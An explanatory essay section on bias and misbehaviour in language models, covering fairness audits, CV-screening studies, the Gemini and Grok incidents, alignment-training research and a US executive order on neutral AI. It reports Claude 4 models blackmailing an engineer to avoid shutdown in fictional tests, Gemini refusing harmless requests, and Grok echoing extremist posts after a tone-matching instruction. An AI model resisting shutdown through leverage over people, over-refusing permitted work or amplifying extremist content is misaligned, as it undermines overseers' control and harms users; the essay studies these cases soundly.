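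Weeber and colleagues gave eleven models and about 500 human respondents per survey the same short descriptions of people. In one survey, Germans rated how close a social relationship they would accept with each person. They gave lower ratings to Muslims and to people from mainly Muslim countries, while some models rated Syrians above Poles. The researchers suspect that naming a group prompts the polite behaviour that models learn in post-training, and found that bias against the same groups persisted in less explicit tests. They also cite work from 2024 in which models showed little prejudice when a text named somebody's race, but a good deal when the person wrote in African American English. If the researchers' suspicion is right, an audit that makes race obvious may test models on a cue that developers trained them to handle.

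Other audits differ on the direction of the bias. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) compared named CVs with nameless copies. One version of Gemini rated an underqualified candidate for a fraud-related job lower whenever the CV had a name, regardless of the sex or race the name suggested. A version of Claude rated named candidates higher for some other jobs. Comparing named CVs only with each other would have missed both effects.

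Employers may also ask a model to summarise CVs and leave the decision to someone else. *Bias in the Tails* (Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026) analysed nearly a million such summaries from four models. The applicant's name hardly affected the facts in a summary, but it did affect the words of praise or criticism, mainly in the most extreme summaries. In a simulation, a second model judged applicants from these summaries, and its judgements became less consistent, shifting in both directions rather than steadily favouring one group. An audit that compares average selection rates, like the one New York City requires, could easily miss this.

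### Gemini's pictures and Grok's instructions

In February 2024 Google's Gemini chatbot produced pictures of German soldiers from 1943 that included Black and Asian people. Google then stopped it from generating pictures of people. Prabhakar Raghavan, then a senior vice-president, wrote in a company blog post on 23 February that Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people, since somebody who asks for football players may well want one, but had failed to allow for requests where a range was clearly wrong. He said the model had also become far more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless requests.

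The company was trying to avoid a known fault of image generators, which can exaggerate the imbalances in their data. Its correction resembles the push of 3 in the nurse example, but no single size of push would have worked, because a correction that suits football players is wrong for German soldiers in 1943. The model had to learn to distinguish such cases. The bias came from a deliberate choice by engineers, though they did not intend the offensive pictures.

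In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok, which answers posts on the social network X, began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. The behaviour came from its instructions, known as the system prompt. xAI said that somebody had changed them without authorisation to make Grok give a specific response on a political topic, and had bypassed the company's review process. The company then began to publish Grok's system prompts.

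On 8 July Grok praised Hitler. xAI apologised four days later and blamed an update that had been active for 16 hours. The update had restored old instructions not to be afraid of offending "politically correct" people and to reflect the tone of the post Grok was answering. xAI said the instructions led Grok to echo extremist posts and that the underlying language model was not at fault. So the extremism came partly from users' posts, which were not training data, and the instruction to match their tone came from the company. But another model with the same instructions might have refused to echo the posts, so training probably mattered too.

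Later that month xAI reported that when users asked Grok 4 what it thought about a subject, it sometimes searched for the views of xAI or its owner, Elon Musk, though nobody had written this into its instructions. The company explained that the model had reasoned that an AI has no opinions, and so had looked for its maker's. xAI changed the prompt to discourage this.

### When training doesn't convey what the developer wants

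In Anthropic's tests using fictional scenarios, Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down, behavior the company had not intended. These tests concern misconduct, not unfair treatment of groups, but they show that training can fail to convey a developer's wishes.

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Teaching Claude Why* that the model behaved badly in tests mainly because of a gap in its safety training. That training consisted almost entirely of ordinary chats, while the tests let the model act through software tools. They think that in this unfamiliar setting the model fell back on what it had learned in pre-training about how AIs behave in dramatic stories. It behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

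Training Claude on about 10,000 examples of an AI behaving well in scenarios like those in the test reduced misconduct only from 22 to 15 per cent. When the answers also explained the ethical reasons for behaving well, the rate fell to about 3 per cent. But training on cases like the test didn't improve results on separate audits. Training on a much smaller set of conversations, in which Claude advised users about their own dilemmas, worked as well on the test and led to better results on an older version of the company's audit.

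Claude wrote most of this advice. The researchers had it invent the dilemmas, draft answers and rewrite them to fit the constitution. Without the final rewrite, the misconduct rate was 19 per cent instead of about 1 per cent. It is hard to say whether the improvement came from the engineers who wrote the principles, the earlier model that used them to produce the data, or the data itself.

Written principles can also change what a model learns from later training. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) first trained models on documents about different principles, then gave them all the same examples of good behaviour. The models could end up with different values. Kutasov and colleagues found that the benefits of such documents survived later training. In OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, however, the effects of documents about badly behaved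 AIs tended to disappear once the model had been trained to reason, and documents about well-behaved AIs made no substantial difference in more realistic tests. Companies don't yet know which result to expect with a new model.

Lindsey (2026) writes in Anthropic's *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change it only in narrow contexts. Training for fairness may have the same problem. A developer could train a model to treat people equally when a prompt mentions race, but find that it still treats them unequally when only their dialect suggests their race.

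### The federal demand for neutral models

In July 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which gives the Gemini pictures as an example of what it is meant to stop. Under the order, agencies should buy only language models that follow two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. Truth-seeking includes historical accuracy and admitting uncertainty. Neutrality means that developers must not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" in a model's answers, unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. A vendor that breaks these terms may have to pay to have its model removed.

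The order applies only to what the government buys, but a company that wants federal contracts may prefer not to maintain a separate model for other customers. Guidance from the White House budget office in December 2025 relies largely on documentation. Agencies are to ask vendors for things like a description of the model and a way for users to report bad answers.

Neutrality is no easier to define for a language model than for a search engine or a hiring model. Suppose 70 per cent of the public supports a policy and 70 per cent of economists oppose it. A chatbot could give each side equal space, follow the public or follow the economists, and somebody could call each approach neutral. The order names only one example of an ideological dogma, diversity, equity and inclusion, so it gives vendors little guidance on other biases, such as Qwen's preference for China.

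The word "intentionally" creates another difficulty. If pre-training text leans left, as Ceron and colleagues found, a developer that leaves the lean alone has not intentionally encoded anything. A developer that corrects it has to decide where the political centre is, which is itself a political judgement. The order therefore seems easier on the developer that does nothing, even if the one that intervenes produces a more balanced model.

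Vendors may meet the neutrality requirement partly by disclosing system prompts and other documents. Disclosure would help with a case like Grok's, where the instruction was a few sentences that anybody could read. It would help much less with a preference spread across billions of weights. To find such a preference, an agency would have to test the model, preferably in more than one language. In Bladon and Bent's study, the French model Mistral disfavoured France in English and favoured it in French, although the comparison is uncertain because Mistral tended not to pick either country in English.

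### Are language models weapons of math destruction?

O'Neil's original criteria were opacity, scale and damage. Language models easily meet the criterion of scale. When many employers screen applicants with the same model, small gaps add up. If two groups each have 100,000 applicants, a gap of 3.01 percentage points in their interview rates means about 3,000 more interviews for one group.

A model's damage depends on its use, so it makes more sense to apply O'Neil's test to each deployed system than to the model itself. She described her method in similar terms, telling SuperDataScience that she really audits bureaucracies.

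Large language models are only partly opaque. Nobody can follow a calculation that involves billions of weights, and developers seldom publish their ratings or the guidelines behind them. Yet outsiders can question a language model as often as they like. Gao and colleagues tested 14 of them through ordinary commercial services, which Loomis could not have done with COMPAS. An applicant who tried this, though, would not know what instructions the employer had added, and different instructions might produce a different gap.

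O'Neil's revised list from 2026 includes lack of choice, which applies to some chatbots more than others. People can usually avoid companion chatbots, but they have less choice about customer service. She says companies have replaced customer service staff with AI because they can get away with it, and that people call only when they are desperate. Job applicants may not even know that a language model is processing their CVs.

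She also recommends that every large system have a "cockpit", a set of instruments that measure everything its owner can imagine going wrong. She learned in finance how easily people can game a single number. For a model that screens CVs, one instrument would measure the average gap between groups. Another should count how often changing only the name changes the answer, because Llama-3.1-8B's average gap of 3.01 points barely reflects its 3,643 such cases.
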